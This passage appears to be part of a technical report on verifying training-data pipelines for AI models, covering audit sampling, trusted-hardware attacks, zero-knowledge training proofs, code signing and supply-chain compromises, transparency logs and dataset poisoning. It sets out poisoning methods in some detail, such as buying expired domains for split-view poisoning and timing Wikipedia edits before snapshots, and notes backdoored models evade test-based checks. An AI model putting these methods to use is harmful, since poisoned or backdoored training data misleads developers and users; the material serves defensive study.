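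Published detection rates depend heavily on how much the attacker changes. Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, simulated 200 participants training a shared model while an auditor checked a random 5% of their training steps. Over two rounds, the auditor detected altered learning rates more than 95% of the time and forbidden training data more than 97% of the time. By the formula above, a 5% sample gives a 95% chance of detection only if the attacker alters at least 59 steps, and an attacker who altered five would usually go undetected.

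#### Several independent runs

A company that outsources its filtering can hire two or more providers to do the same job. If their manifests differ only at shard 417, a referee can settle the dispute by rerunning only that shard. According to Xia and colleagues, such schemes need only one honest provider among several, but they don't let a single outsider verify the result independently.

Training takes much more computing power to repeat. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) object in *zkLLMPoT* that auditing by re-execution either exposes private data and weights to the auditor or requires as much computing power as the original training run.

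### Trusted hardware

A trusted execution environment can show the merge which program ran without repeating the work. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) explains one such design, in which the processor encrypts the memory of a virtual machine to protect it from the cloud company's software and from other customers. The filter could use it as follows:

1. When the virtual machine starts, the chip computes a digest of the code it loads.
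2. The filter creates a signing key inside the protected machine and requests a report containing the code digest and a digest of its new public key.
3. A separate security processor on the chip signs the report with a key that AMD certifies.
4. The merge verifies AMD's certificate and the signature on the report, and compares the code digest with that of the filter it expects.
5. The merge then accepts checkpoints signed with the filter's new key.

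Atlas attaches similar evidence to each transformation. This method takes little computation compared with a rerun. Akgül and colleagues ran the program that controls their training inside a trusted execution environment, which added 3% to 6% to the running time. Spoczynski and colleagues cite another team that kept the overhead below 10% for models such as Llama 2.

The code digest covers only what the machine loads at the start. If the filter later reads a list of blocked words from a shared disk, somebody can change that list without changing the code digest, so the filter's checkpoint needs a separate digest of the list. The filter must also verify the collector's checkpoint inside the protected machine, because storage and networks lie outside the protected area. Encrypted memory doesn't protect against a faulty processor. A core that computes file sizes wrongly will do so inside the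 protected machine too, and the report will still be genuine.

#### Attacks on the hardware

In 2025 researchers disclosed two practical attacks, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, on processors with these protections. Both require an attacker to insert a small device, called an interposer, between a computer's memory modules and their slots (*TEE Anchor*, 2026). TEE.fail records the encrypted data passing through and works out secrets from patterns in that data. Battering RAM makes several memory addresses lead to the same physical location and uses the overlap to extract secrets.

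Both attacks exploit the way the processor encrypts memory. Writing K for the key, the encrypted value depends only on the address and the data:

ciphertext = E(K, address, data)

The same data at the same address always produce the same ciphertext, so an observer can tell when a value returns to what it was before. An older Intel design for consumer computers resisted this kind of attack by changing an extra encryption input at every write. A software update can't add that protection to current processors, because the hardware does the encryption.

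*TEE Anchor* notes that machines in well-guarded data centres are harder to attack, because somebody has to install the interposer by hand. This offers little protection when the company doesn't trust the data centre's operator. *AMD SEV-SNP* acknowledges that its design treats the operator of the cloud software as untrusted and the operator of the building as trusted, although the same company usually runs both. Atlas has a similar weakness, because its untrusted provider is best placed to carry out the physical attacks that it leaves out of scope. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) argues that threat models for trusted hardware should include physical access.

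*Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, published in May 2026, describes how to use software, without physical access, to extract the root secret behind the attestation keys of AMD's EPYC Milan processors, the first generation with SEV-SNP. AMD designed these keys to change with each version of the chip's firmware, so that a report would show whether the firmware was out of date. Someone with the root secret can compute the keys for other versions and sign a report that appears to come from a fully updated chip.

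An intruder who extracts one chip's attestation key can sign reports for programs that never ran on that chip, including reports about jobs on an ordinary computer. The merge should accept reports only from a list of known machines, and remove a machine from the list if its processor model turns out to be vulnerable. Rerunning a random sample of the filter's work on unrelated hardware would also reveal many false reports, because forging a report doesn't change the correct output.

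### Proving that a data query ran correctly

A zero-knowledge proof lets a checker confirm the result of a computation without repeating it, seeing the private data or trusting a chip maker. The prover first publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the data much as a digest does. In *VerfGraph* (2026), a system for querying databases of linked records, an accepted proof means that the prover knows a valid evaluation of the declared query on the committed data.

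To build a proof, the prover translates each operation into equations that hold only if the result is correct. *PoneglyphDB* (2024), which proves queries in the database language SQL, contains a small example that would suit a filter removing duplicates. The filter sorts the pages by digest, which puts duplicates next to each other. For two neighbours with values v1 and v2, it needs a mark b that is 1 if they are equal and 0 if they differ. The prover supplies a number p, and the proof enforces two equations:

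- b = 1 − (v1 − v2) · p
- b · (v1 − v2) = 0

If the values are equal, the first equation gives b = 1 whatever p is. If they differ, the second equation forces b to be 0, and the prover must supply p = 1/(v1 − v2) to satisfy the first. The filter therefore can't mark two different pages as duplicates or miss a real duplicate pair. Other equations handle record accounting by establishing that the sorted list contains exactly the original records.

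Proving a *PoneglyphDB* query that filtered, grouped, sorted and totalled records took 180 seconds for a table of 60,000 rows and 683 seconds for 240,000. Checking the smaller proof took 0.6 seconds. *Zero-Knowledge Verifiable Graph Query Evaluation via Expansion-Centric Operator Decomposition* (2025) also found that, for databases of up to 180,000 rows, proving time and memory grew in proportion to the data while checking time hardly changed.

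If that pattern continued to 10,000,000 records, *PoneglyphDB* would need about eight hours and 213 gigabytes of memory, which would be feasible for a monthly crawl. But these tests used short database entries, whereas the example's web pages average about 5,000 bytes each, so a proof that covered the full text would take far more time and memory.

Proofs of image edits have become much faster, which is somewhat encouraging. Balan and colleagues report that an early system, PhotoProof, took 306 seconds to prove a simple edit to a 128-by-128-pixel image. A later system proves redactions of ultra-high-definition images in under a second.

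#### Filters that use AI

If the filter uses a language model to judge pages, the company has to prove the model's calculations too. Xia and colleagues list a system called DeepProve, which handles 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters. The 10,000,000 pages contain roughly 13 billion tokens, which would take one machine about 140 years. A newer system, Attestable, handles 53 tokens a second for Gemma 4, a model with 31 billion parameters, on a single H100 graphics processor. At that rate, about 2,800 such processors could finish the job in a day. Both estimates are rough because the tests measured tasks other than scoring pages, but a company could already prove a random sample of the filter's decisions.

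#### Linking a proof to a signed checkpoint

The proof must also be about the data that the collector signed. Otherwise, whoever runs the filter could commit to different pages and correctly prove that those were filtered. One way to prevent this is to prove that the committed pages have the Merkle root in the collector's checkpoint. This takes a lot of computation if the root was computed with SHA-256, which works on individual bits that are hard to express as equations over large numbers. Akgül and colleagues instead use a hash function designed for proofs, such as Poseidon. The collector could add a second Merkle root, computed with that function, to its checkpoint.

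Each later step needs the same kind of link. Balan and colleagues suggest that every proof take the previous step's commitments as input and include a commitment to its own output. For the steps before training, researchers have proposed proofs of basic operations such as filtering and joining tables, but these don't cover the conversions that each model needs.

### Proving how a model was trained

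*ZKBoost* (2026), which deals with models made of decision trees, defines a proof of training so that anyone who produces a valid one must know a dataset from which the declared algorithm yields the model. A valid proof establishes nothing about the dataset's quality, and it applies to the signed dataset only if it is linked to that dataset's commitment.

Proving that training was done correctly is much harder than proving it for a single use of a model. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that training runs for a long time and often involves randomness, and that each step depends on the state left by the previous one. Liang and colleagues report that Kaizen, a 2024 system, took 882 seconds to prove one training step for an image model with 10.1 million parameters.

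Recent work on language models therefore concentrates on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap form of fine-tuning. LoRA leaves an existing weight matrix W unchanged and trains two thin matrices, B and A, so that the model uses:

W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. B commonly has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, so together they contain only 65,536 numbers, and the prover has far fewer updates to account for.

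In *zkLoRA*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that one such training step was computed correctly, including the model's prediction, the gradients and the update. Akgül and colleagues also prove that each training example came from a committed dataset, and combine the proofs of all the steps into one. Liang and colleagues instead have the trainer prove what score the finished weights achieve on a test text, without proving how it obtained those weights. The auditor first chooses how to score the model, then the trainer commits to the weights, and then the auditor chooses the test text.

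| Source | What one proof covers | Model size | Proving time | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liao and colleagues | One LoRA step on one example | 3 to 13 billion parameters | 122 to 249 s, plus 156 to 554 s for commitments | 1.9 to 3.7 s |
| Akgül and colleagues | One LoRA step, linked to a dataset | Not reported | 17 to 31 s | Under 0.01 s |
| Liang and colleagues | Score on 512 tokens of the auditor's text | 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters | 41 to 59 s | Under 0.5 s |
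| Liang and colleagues | Score on 512 tokens of the auditor's text | 13 billion parameters | 131 s | Under 0.5 s |

Xia and colleagues calculate that the proof by Liao and colleagues takes about 1,000 times as long as the training step. Proving a fine-tuning run on 10,000 examples, one per step, would take two to four weeks on one graphics processor, not counting the commitments. Much of the overhead comes from accounting for every activation and gradient. For a model with 7 billion parameters, one step uses about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total, and fits on an 80-gigabyte processor only because the system handles one layer at a time.

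The times Liang and colleagues report don't grow with the length of the training run, but they are sums of separate measurements for the main operations, not timings of a complete proof. A good score is also weak evidence about the training data, because a model with a backdoor can score well on any text that doesn't contain the trigger.

Akgül and colleagues link their training proof to the dataset through a Merkle tree. Each entry combines an example with its source, its licence and a digest of the code that prepared it. The proof can enforce rules about these labels, such as a limit on medical examples in each pass through the data. But it starts from the prepared example, so it doesn't show that the code identified in the label produced that example. If this pipeline's filter or tokeniser altered the text and attached the right label, the training proof would still be valid.

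The equations may also differ from the program the engineers wrote. Training normally uses floating-point numbers, while these proofs use whole numbers and approximate some functions with tables. In tests by Akgül and colleagues, models trained this way had 2% to 3% higher perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Similarly, Balan and colleagues point out that with proofs about a model's answers, the user has to trust that the equations represent the real model faithfully. Someone therefore has to review the translation into equations as well as the original code.

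### When the declared program is the wrong one

Suppose the filter should reject pages in which more than 20% of the lines are repeats, but a programmer types 2%. The filter now throws out most song lyrics and many recipes. A rerun produces the same output, the trusted hardware correctly reports the code digest, and a zero-knowledge proof correctly shows that the program's rules produce this output. All three methods can show that the declared program ran, but not that it was the right program.

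People can find such mistakes by checking the list of rejected pages. If a reviewer reads 300 rejected pages chosen at random and agrees with every rejection, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the rejections are wrong. With 1,800,000 rejected pages, almost 18,000 rejections could still be wrong.

A small, deliberate bias is harder to find by sampling. If an insider adds a rule that removes 500 pages about one company, a sample of 300 has about an 8% chance of including any of them. A reviewer is more likely to notice the rule by reading the filter's code and its lists of blocked words and sites. The digests in the signed checkpoint identify which versions to read.

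## Whose signature it is, and what happens when the signer cannot be trusted

A valid signature on the collector's checkpoint establishes that somebody used a particular private key. To conclude from this that the team in charge of the collector approved the data, the company has to accept four more premises:

1. The key belongs to the collector.
2. Nobody else could use the key.
3. The collector's team meant to sign these data.
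4. The team had the authority to sign them.

Sigstore's *Threat Model* describes similar limits for signatures made with its tools. A valid signature shows that the signer logged in under a certain identity at a certain time. It doesn't show that the signer should have been able to log in, that they should have signed that message, or that the content is good.

### How each premise can fail

An intruder who can edit the filter's configuration can add their own public key to the collector's entry, and the filter will then accept anything the intruder signs as if the collector had signed it.

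Someone other than the signer may be able to use the private key, for example if an engineer leaves a copy in a backup that many colleagues can read. MITRE's *Subvert Trust Controls* (2020), an entry in a catalogue of attack methods, notes that attackers create, acquire or steal signing certificates, and that the resulting signatures are valid.

The collector may also sign data that its team never meant to approve. If a separate job signs the finished shards, someone who alters a shard and updates the manifest before the job runs gets a valid signature without needing access to the key.

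Finally, the signer may lack authority. On 1 June 2026 an attacker published 96 malicious versions of 32 Red Hat packages on npm, a public registry of JavaScript software, all with valid signed provenance. The attacker had used malware in a code editor extension to take over a GitHub account, according to Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026).

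SafeDep's *Mini Shai-Hulud "Miasma"* (2026) explains why npm accepted the packages. npm checked which repository and build file they came from, but not which branch (a parallel version of the code). The attacker created temporary branches, rewrote the build file there and published from them, so nobody reviewed the changes. The provenance accurately recorded the unusual branch names, but npm had no rule against them.

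The example pipeline would have the same weakness if every run of the filter could use the filter's production key. A colleague testing new spam rules would then produce checkpoints that the merge accepts. Giving test runs a separate key prevents this.

An insider is harder to stop because the company gave that person the key. The NSA and its partner agencies recommend signing the original data and having anyone who later changes it sign the new version. This identifies who made a change but doesn't prevent a bad one. If the merge also requires a second person's signature, a dishonest engineer needs an accomplice or a colleague who signs without reviewing the change.

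### Certificates and short-lived keys

With only five nodes, the company can copy the public keys into each node's configuration by hand. This becomes impractical when thousands of outsiders use a dataset. They can instead rely on a certificate authority, an organisation that checks who holds a key and signs a certificate stating that the key belongs to a certain name for a certain period. Recipients then need only the authority's public key, but they have to trust the authority not to give anyone else a certificate in the collector's name.

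Traditional certificates typically last for years. The signer has to protect the private key all that time and re-sign everything before the certificate expires, as Sigstore points out. Sigstore's alternative is to create a new key for each signing and tie it to a login. Sigstore's *Security model* describes the method, which would work like this for the collector:

1. The collector generates a key pair in memory and never writes the private key to disk.
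2. It logs in to an identity provider, such as Google or GitHub, and receives a token that confirms the login. Automated jobs can do this without a person present.
3. It sends the token and its new public key to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority.
4. Fulcio checks the token, issues a certificate that ties the key to the login name for a short time, say from 18:40 to 18:50, and publishes the certificate in a public log.
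5. The collector signs its checkpoint and obtains a trusted record of the time.
6. It stores the signature and certificate in a second public log, Rekor, and discards the private key.

The filter later checks that Fulcio issued the certificate, that the certificate is in the public log and that it contains the login name expected for the collector. It then verifies the signature and confirms that the recorded time falls between 18:40 and 18:50. The certificate has long expired by the time of these checks, but it only needs to have been valid when the collector signed.

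With this method, the company has to guard the login instead of guarding a signing key for years. The table shows what an attacker gains by taking over different parts of the system.

| What the attacker controls | What the attacker can sign | Detection and recovery |
|---|---|---|
| One login account | Anything that account may sign | The owner can find unexpected signatures in the logs and recover the account |
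| An identity provider | Anything its users may sign | The users can find unexpected signatures in the logs |
| Fulcio | Anything, in any name | Owners can find unexpected certificates, and Sigstore can withdraw trust in Fulcio |
| Sigstore's root keys | Anything, by impersonating all of its services | Monitors may notice, but Sigstore can't recover by itself |

Sigstore keeps its root keys offline and spreads them among five people at different organisations, three of whom must approve a change. Ordinary accounts are much easier to take over. In November 2026, attackers used compromised maintainer accounts to publish a malicious version of the JavaScript library bee-js, according to Socket's *Malicious bee-js npm Release and Swarm Desktop Releases Deliver SleepyDuck Ethereum C2* (2026). Sigstore recommends that signers protect their accounts with a second factor, such as a hardware key,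 but recipients cannot check through the login protocol whether a signer has done so.

### Revocation and the time of signing

Suppose a thief copies the collector's long-lived key on 10 November, and the company finds out on 20 November. The company revokes the key, telling recipients to stop trusting it. Recipients would lose years of good data if they rejected everything the key ever signed, but if they reject only checkpoints dated 10 November or later, the thief can sign a false checkpoint dated 5 October. After a theft, recipients therefore can't rely on the time in the signer's own statement.

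Recipients need a time from somebody else. The collector can send the digest of each new signature to a timestamp authority, which returns a signed statement of when it received the digest. The thief can't get a statement dated before the theft, so recipients can keep accepting signatures with earlier timestamps and reject the rest.

Sigstore's *Timestamps* recommends timestamping the signature and not just the data. Anyone can request a timestamp for any data, so a thief could get one for an altered dataset in October, steal the key in November and then sign the dataset. The October timestamp would make that signature look a month older than it is.

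Recipients also have to trust whoever supplies the time. The first version of Rekor used its internal clock and kept the time outside its Merkle tree, so its operator could change a recorded time undetected. Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* explains that the second version leaves timestamps to a separate authority. NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing* describes a tool that will not sign for the new log without such an authority.

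A timestamp is less useful when nobody knows when the key was stolen. In October 2026 a hacker used a developer's GitHub account to put malware into releases from the French cloud company OVHcloud. Analysts found that somebody had compromised the account about seven months earlier, according to Help Net Security's *Info-stealing malware slipped into OVHcloud CLI releases on GitHub* (2026). If a company dates a theft too late, false checkpoints signed between the actual theft and that date will pass verification. It is safer to use the last date the key was certainly secure as the cutoff, and to compare all data signed since then with backups or a rerun.

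Short-lived keys mostly avoid the need for revocation, because a key stolen after its certificate expires can't produce a signature with an acceptable time. They don't help if a thief has the owner's login, since Fulcio will keep issuing certificates until the owner regains the account. The thief's entries also stay in Rekor permanently, according to the description of a KubeCon (2025) talk. The company therefore needs its own list of checkpoints to reject, with an expiry date so that an attacker can't keep recipients on an old copy.

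A quantum computer that could work out private keys from today's public keys would have the same effect as stealing every key at once. The NSA and its partners therefore advise organisations to adopt quantum-resistant signatures for data used in training, fine-tuning and later adjustments to a model. Two of NIST's post-quantum standards are for signatures. Certificates and timestamps need the same change, because otherwise a forger could attack those instead.

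### Harmful software with valid signatures

Two attacks in spring 2026 show how an intruder can obtain valid signatures without breaking any cryptography. Both involved software, which companies have been signing for much longer than datasets.

#### TanStack

On 11 May attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a family of open-source JavaScript libraries. This took six minutes, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026). Each package had valid signed provenance that correctly named TanStack's repository and build process. The attack then spread to more than 170 packages, including some published under the name of the AI company Mistral.

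SLSA (2026), a project that defines security levels for building software, describes how the attackers got the signatures:

1. They proposed a change to the code, and a badly configured automatic check ran their code with the project's own permissions.
2. Their code planted files in a cache, a store of downloaded components that TanStack's release process later reused.
3. When the release process ran, the planted files read its login token from memory and used the token to sign and publish the packages.

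The malicious packages came from TanStack's own build process, so a rule that accepted only packages built there would not have stopped them. The SLSA project argues that a build platform at its level 3 would have stopped this attack, because level 3 prevents one build from altering another's cache or reaching the signing key. The provenance built into npm meets only level 2, which doesn't require that separation. The project has an interest in defending its levels, but it concedes that they don't cover the misconfigured check that let the attackers in.

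The one visible clue was that packages had appeared during both release runs, even though the runs ended in failure. An alert for this combination would have exposed the attack within minutes.

#### DAEMON Tools

From 8 April, the official website of DAEMON Tools, a Windows program for opening disk images, offered installers that contained a backdoor and were signed with the developer's genuine certificate. Kaspersky (2026), the security company that discovered the attack in early May, recorded several thousand attempted infections in more than 100 countries. Only about a dozen machines also received a more capable backdoor, which suggests that the attackers were choosing their victims.

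Help Net Security's *Attackers compromised Daemon Tools software to deliver backdoors* (2026) reports that the developer later said somebody had interfered with its infrastructure and that the installers were affected "within our build environment". If so, the attackers may not have needed to steal the signing key, because the company's normal process would have signed whatever the build produced.

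In the OVHcloud attack, the hacker instead replaced finished files on the download page. Users who verified the software against a separate record of the source code were unaffected.

#### What carries over to datasets

A filter is exposed to strangers, much like TanStack's automatic check, because it reads pages that anyone can write. An attacker could write a page that exploits a bug in the filter and runs their code there. If the filter holds its own signing key, the attacker can sign any dataset in the filter's name. The company can limit the damage by giving the key to a separate program that hashes the finished shards itself and signs only for scheduled jobs that ended successfully. That program would still sign a dataset that the attacker altered during a normal run, as probably happened with DAEMON Tools.

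SLSA also recommends rebuilding software on independent machines, which don't share a poisoned cache. Rerunning the filter or the tokeniser elsewhere has the same benefit, but rerunning the collector works less well because many web pages will have changed before a second crawl.

Altered data may also be harder to notice than altered software. The DAEMON Tools backdoor contacted a server with a suspicious address, which security software can detect, whereas an altered web page in a training set does nothing until a model learns from it.

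### Two customers, two datasets

Suppose the company sells its crawl to two customers. Customer A receives the dataset with the manifest digest 7c1e...04b2. Customer B receives a version with 3,000 altered pages and the manifest digest 58fa...d310. Both checkpoints have the name "web-crawl" and the version 2026-11-02, both are signed with the collector's key, and each customer's checks succeed.

Equivocation means signing different versions of the same dataset for different recipients. A dishonest signer might do this to harm one customer, or to show an auditor a cleaner dataset than the one it sells. A thief with the key could tamper with one company's data and leave everyone else's alone, which makes discovery less likely.

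If the customers compare digests, they see the difference immediately. They can also show the two signed statements to others as evidence, and the signer can explain them only by admitting a mistake or a misused key. But customers of the same dataset may not know each other, and competitors may not want to reveal what they train on.

### How a transparency log exposes equivocation

A transparency log lets them compare indirectly. Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) describes how the Go programming language uses one to record the correct digest of each published module. For the crawl, the procedure would be:

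1. The collector sends each signed checkpoint to the log.
2. The log's operator adds it to a growing Merkle tree, signs the new root and returns a proof that the checkpoint is in the tree.
3. The customer verifies the checkpoint and the proof, and rejects any checkpoint that isn't in the log.
4. Monitors read every new entry and look for two different digests under the same name and version.

If the collector logs both checkpoints, a monitor finds the conflict. If it logs only A's, B rejects the data because B's checkpoint has no valid proof. The customers don't need to contact each other, and the log only has to contain the checkpoints, not the pages.

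The log's operator could still help a dishonest signer by keeping two trees, one with A's checkpoint and one with B's. Each customer would receive a valid proof, but for a different root, so the split would be detectable only if somebody compared the roots. Sigstore's threat model includes this attack, in which someone takes over a log and shows different users different contents. Google's 2025 announcement of a signing library for AI models therefore goes too far when it says that a public log makes such split views impossible.

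Customers can compare roots themselves or rely on witnesses, independent parties that check each new root and confirm that the log has only grown. Two roots for the same number of entries must be identical. If the numbers differ, the operator must supply the same short proof of growth as for a stream, which it cannot do if A and B have seen conflicting entries. When Sigstore released Rekor's second version, it was still planning to build witnessing into the log.

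#### Who has to watch the log

Someone has to check a log for it to be useful in detecting tampering. Trail of Bits has worked on rekor-monitor, a program that checks Rekor for changes to old entries and alerts people when somebody signs under their identity. The collector's owner can use these alerts to discover a stolen key or login. The alerts don't help if the owner deliberately signs conflicting checkpoints, so a customer or an independent monitor also has to look for conflicting entries.

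The monitor's rule must also be precise, because a dishonest collector could log A's dataset as "web-crawl" and B's as "web-crawl-eu" to avoid conflicting entries. To prevent this, customers need to agree on the exact name and version they expect, and the collector must use a new version number whenever it corrects a dataset.

#### Why a log entry is not approval

A log records malicious entries as well as legitimate ones. In September 2026, somebody used a maintainer's account to publish a malicious version of a small npm package, which remained the latest version for almost 36 minutes. Its provenance is still in Sigstore's public log and correctly identifies the attacker's change to the code, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (2026). The entry is useful to investigators, but it didn't stop anyone from installing the package.

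If the collector gives every customer the same 3,000 altered pages, the log contains one checkpoint for that version and all the roots match, so monitors find no discrepancy to report.

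## Data that was already bad when it was signed

If the collector downloads 3,000 pages written to mislead a model, it signs them along with the other 9,997,000, and every later check succeeds. The company knows that the trainer has the data the collector signed. To trust the data, the company also has to assume that the pages came from the sources it chose, are true, together represent what the model should learn, and are lawful to use and safe to train on. A signature gives some evidence about the sources but none about the other assumptions.

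### Four kinds of integrity

*The AI Agents of Tomorrow Need Data Integrity*, a 2025 essay on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, divides integrity into four kinds, which is more precise than the two senses in the US intelligence lexicon. The last column of the table applies the four kinds to the example pipeline.

| Kind of integrity | What it concerns | What signed checkpoints contribute |
|---|---|---|
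| Input | Quality and authenticity of the data entering a system | Evidence of who supplied the data, but not of their quality |
| Processing | Whether the system transforms its inputs correctly | A record of the claimed step, which somebody can test by other means |
| Storage | Correctness of the data while stored or in transfer | Detection of almost any later change or loss |
| Contextual | Whether the use of the data respects norms and expectations | A signed licence or purpose, which somebody still has to check |

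The essay cites a fatal Boeing 737 MAX crash in 2018, in which faulty sensor data made a flight-control system repeatedly push the plane's nose down. It recommends signing sensor data and comparing several inputs. Signing would reveal a forged reading, but a broken sensor's wrong readings would also have valid signatures, so only the comparison would help catch them. In another example, NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because one program calculated thrust in pound-seconds and another expected newton-seconds. The digests of those numbers could have matched at both ends.

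The boundaries between the four kinds aren't sharp. The essay classifies the 2020 SolarWinds attack as a storage failure, but the hackers had broken into the process that packaged the company's software, as the DAEMON Tools attackers probably did.

### Images that change after somebody lists them

Many image datasets are too large to distribute, or contain pictures that the maintainers have no right to copy. The maintainers instead publish a list with a web address and a caption for each image, and users download the images from the original sites. An image can change after it is listed and before a user downloads it. In split-view poisoning, an attacker exploits this to give users different images from those the maintainers saw, most simply by buying an expired domain.

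Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, measured how much it would cost to control part of a dataset by buying expired domains. They looked up every domain in ten datasets, counted those that had expired and checked which were for sale. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of the 408 million images it lists. For $1,000, the share rose to at least 0.05%, or about 200,000 images.

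A dataset can be vulnerable from the day it is released. COYO-700M came out in August 2022 after nearly a year of collection, and by then someone could already have bought the domains behind 0.1% of its images for $1,000.

The attack affects only people who download the images after the attacker buys the expired domains. To find out whether anyone was still downloading them, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains for each dataset, logged the requests, and answered each with an error message. They counted a download only when a single internet address requested at least 90% of the dataset's images on those domains and at least half of that address's requests to the domains were for that dataset. Over six months, they recorded more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

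They then tested the effect on a local copy of LAION-400M. They replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, and trained an image-recognition model on the result. Buying a domain doesn't give control of the captions, so they chose images whose captions already suited the attack, on domains costing $1,000 in total. They tried to make the model misclassify one particular picture and succeeded 60% of the time. In a second test, 1,000 poisoned images made a safety filter label a chosen picture as unsafe more than 90% of the time.

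Carlini and colleagues found no sign that anyone had carried out such an attack. In one dataset of 3.3 million images, the only domain that fitted the pattern belonged to a speculator showing advertisements. Their search of LAION-400M was less thorough, covering a few thousand of the 4.2 million domains with altered images.

#### What stored hashes prevent

Stored hashes stop split-view poisoning. The maintainer adds the SHA-256 digest of each image to the list, and the user's download program discards any image that doesn't match. After Carlini and colleagues reported the problem, the maintainers of six of the ten datasets added digests. The researchers also added a verification option to img2dataset, the tool that made about three-quarters of the requests they had logged.

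The digest must cover the image itself. LAION's largest dataset at first came with digests of only the address and caption, which still match after an attacker replaces the image. Somebody also has to check the digests. Two older face datasets, FaceScrub and PubFig, already had image digests, but of the six most popular download scripts for each, only one verified them.

The date of the digest matters too. If a maintainer publishes a list in 2021 and adds digests in 2023 from a fresh download, the digests record whatever the sites served in 2023. If an attacker bought one of the domains in 2022 and replaced its images, the attacker's images would match the digests and any later correction would not. The collector in the example pipeline largely avoids this problem by hashing each page as it arrives.

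### False alarms from harmless changes

Exact hashes also reject many good images. Carlini and colleagues compared a 2018 download of Conceptual Captions, a dataset of 3.3 million images, with a new download from 2023. Of the original images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their old hashes. The other 1.8 million had changed, which can happen when a website recompresses or crops an image or uploads a sharper version.

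A user who enforces the digests therefore keeps only a third of the original dataset. The remaining images may also be biased, because enforcement would remove most images from sites that regularly reprocess their pictures. Someone who needs all 3.3 million images will be tempted to turn verification off.

A perceptual hash seems to offer a compromise. It computes a short fingerprint from the general appearance of a picture, so a recompressed copy has the same fingerprint or a very similar one. COYO-700M includes such fingerprints. They are useful for recognising harmless changes but not for stopping an attacker, for two reasons:

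- A perceptual hash gives many different images the same fingerprint on purpose. An attacker can adjust a poisoned image until it has the right one, which is infeasible with SHA-256.
- A poisoned image may look almost the same as the original, as in the Trainwreck attack, and a perceptual hash is supposed to ignore small differences.

Requiring a closer match would catch more poisoned images but would also bring back the false alarms. The maintainer could avoid the problem by distributing the images directly, but Carlini and colleagues consider this unrealistic for most of these datasets because of cost, privacy and copyright.

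The NSA and its partner agencies suggest that maintainers download the data again from time to time, examine whatever has changed, and remove it or flag it for review. A maintainer who approves a recompressed image can then sign its new digest in a new version. Nobody can examine 1.8 million changed images by hand, so maintainers could start with those from domains that have also changed owner, the combination Carlini and colleagues used to look for past attacks. This would miss an attacker who broke into a site without buying it.

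### Bad edits in an official copy

Wikipedia forbids crawlers on its live site and publishes a complete copy of its articles twice a month. All users can download the same bytes, and a digest lets them detect later changes. But somebody can insert a false statement into an article just before the copying program reaches it, an attack that Carlini and colleagues call frontrunning. Even if an editor corrects the article minutes later, that copy keeps the false statement permanently.

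The attack depends on timing, because an edit made too late misses the copy, and somebody may revert an edit made too early. Wikipedia's program copies the articles in a fixed order and at a similar pace each time, so an attacker can use earlier copies to estimate when it will reach a particular article. Carlini and colleagues conservatively assumed that an attacker could get within an hour of the right moment, and found that about 32% of reversions take longer than that. Allowing for both late edits and early reversions, they estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles.

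The researchers inferred the reversion times from 18 months of editing history and made no edits themselves. The 6.5% estimate also holds only if Wikipedia doesn't block or slow down the attacker, which it very likely would if somebody vandalised articles on that scale. The NSA guidance repeats the figure without this qualification. However, an attacker interested in only a few articles could try again whenever an editor reverted the change. Many smaller Wikipedias were also more vulnerable. Of 35 other languages, 22 had higher estimates than English, and the highest was 25.3%.

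A digest of the official copy preserves the damage, because the vandalised version passes the check and the corrected article fails.

The defences therefore have to work before anyone signs. Wikipedia could copy its articles in random order, so that an attacker wouldn't know when to strike. Editors take an average of 2.5 hours to detect vandalism. If the copying took 24 hours, a malicious edit made at a random time would fail for about 90% of articles:

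1 − 2.5/24 ≈ 0.90

Alternatively, Wikipedia could hold each copy for a day and apply any corrections that trusted editors make in that time. The researchers estimate that lengthening the review from five minutes to a day would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%. Neither defence does much against edits that look correct to human readers or edits to articles that few people watch.

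Waiting a day conflicts with CoSAI's advice to sign as early as possible, but a pipeline can do both. The collector can sign the raw copy immediately, and a review step can sign the corrected copy a day later with the raw copy as its input. The filter should then accept only the corrected copy.

Ordinary web crawls have no original to compare with and no editor who reverts bad changes. Carlini and colleagues suggest trusting an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many different websites, so that an attacker would have to poison many sites instead of one. The NSA guidance adopts this idea.

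### True, representative and lawful

A page can reach the trainer exactly as its author wrote it and still be false. ScienceAlert's *'Poisoned' AI Could Be The Future of Digital Security Risks* describes a January 2025 study in which researchers replaced 0.001% of the tokens in a training dataset with medical misinformation. The resulting models were more likely to repeat harmful medical errors. In the collector's crawl of 10,000,000 pages, or roughly 13 billion tokens, 0.001% would be about 100 pages.

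Some publishers may want models to learn falsehoods. ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation* reports that the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites and social media accounts, has tried to make AI models repeat its propaganda, and that popular chatbots have cited its sites. TechRadar's *Anti-AI activists want to corrupt the data models learn from* reports that some artists, with a different motive, use a tool called Nightshade to subtly alter their pictures before posting them, so that models learn the wrong things from them. The propaganda and the altered pictures are exactly what their owners published, so a correct digest offers no protection against either.

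Representativeness is a property of the whole dataset. If 90% of the collector's pages are in English, the signed manifest makes later changes to that share detectable, but someone still has to decide whether the share suits a model for users in India. The NSA guidance warns against overlap between training and evaluation data. Comparing record digests reveals exact copies that appear in both sets, but not near-copies.

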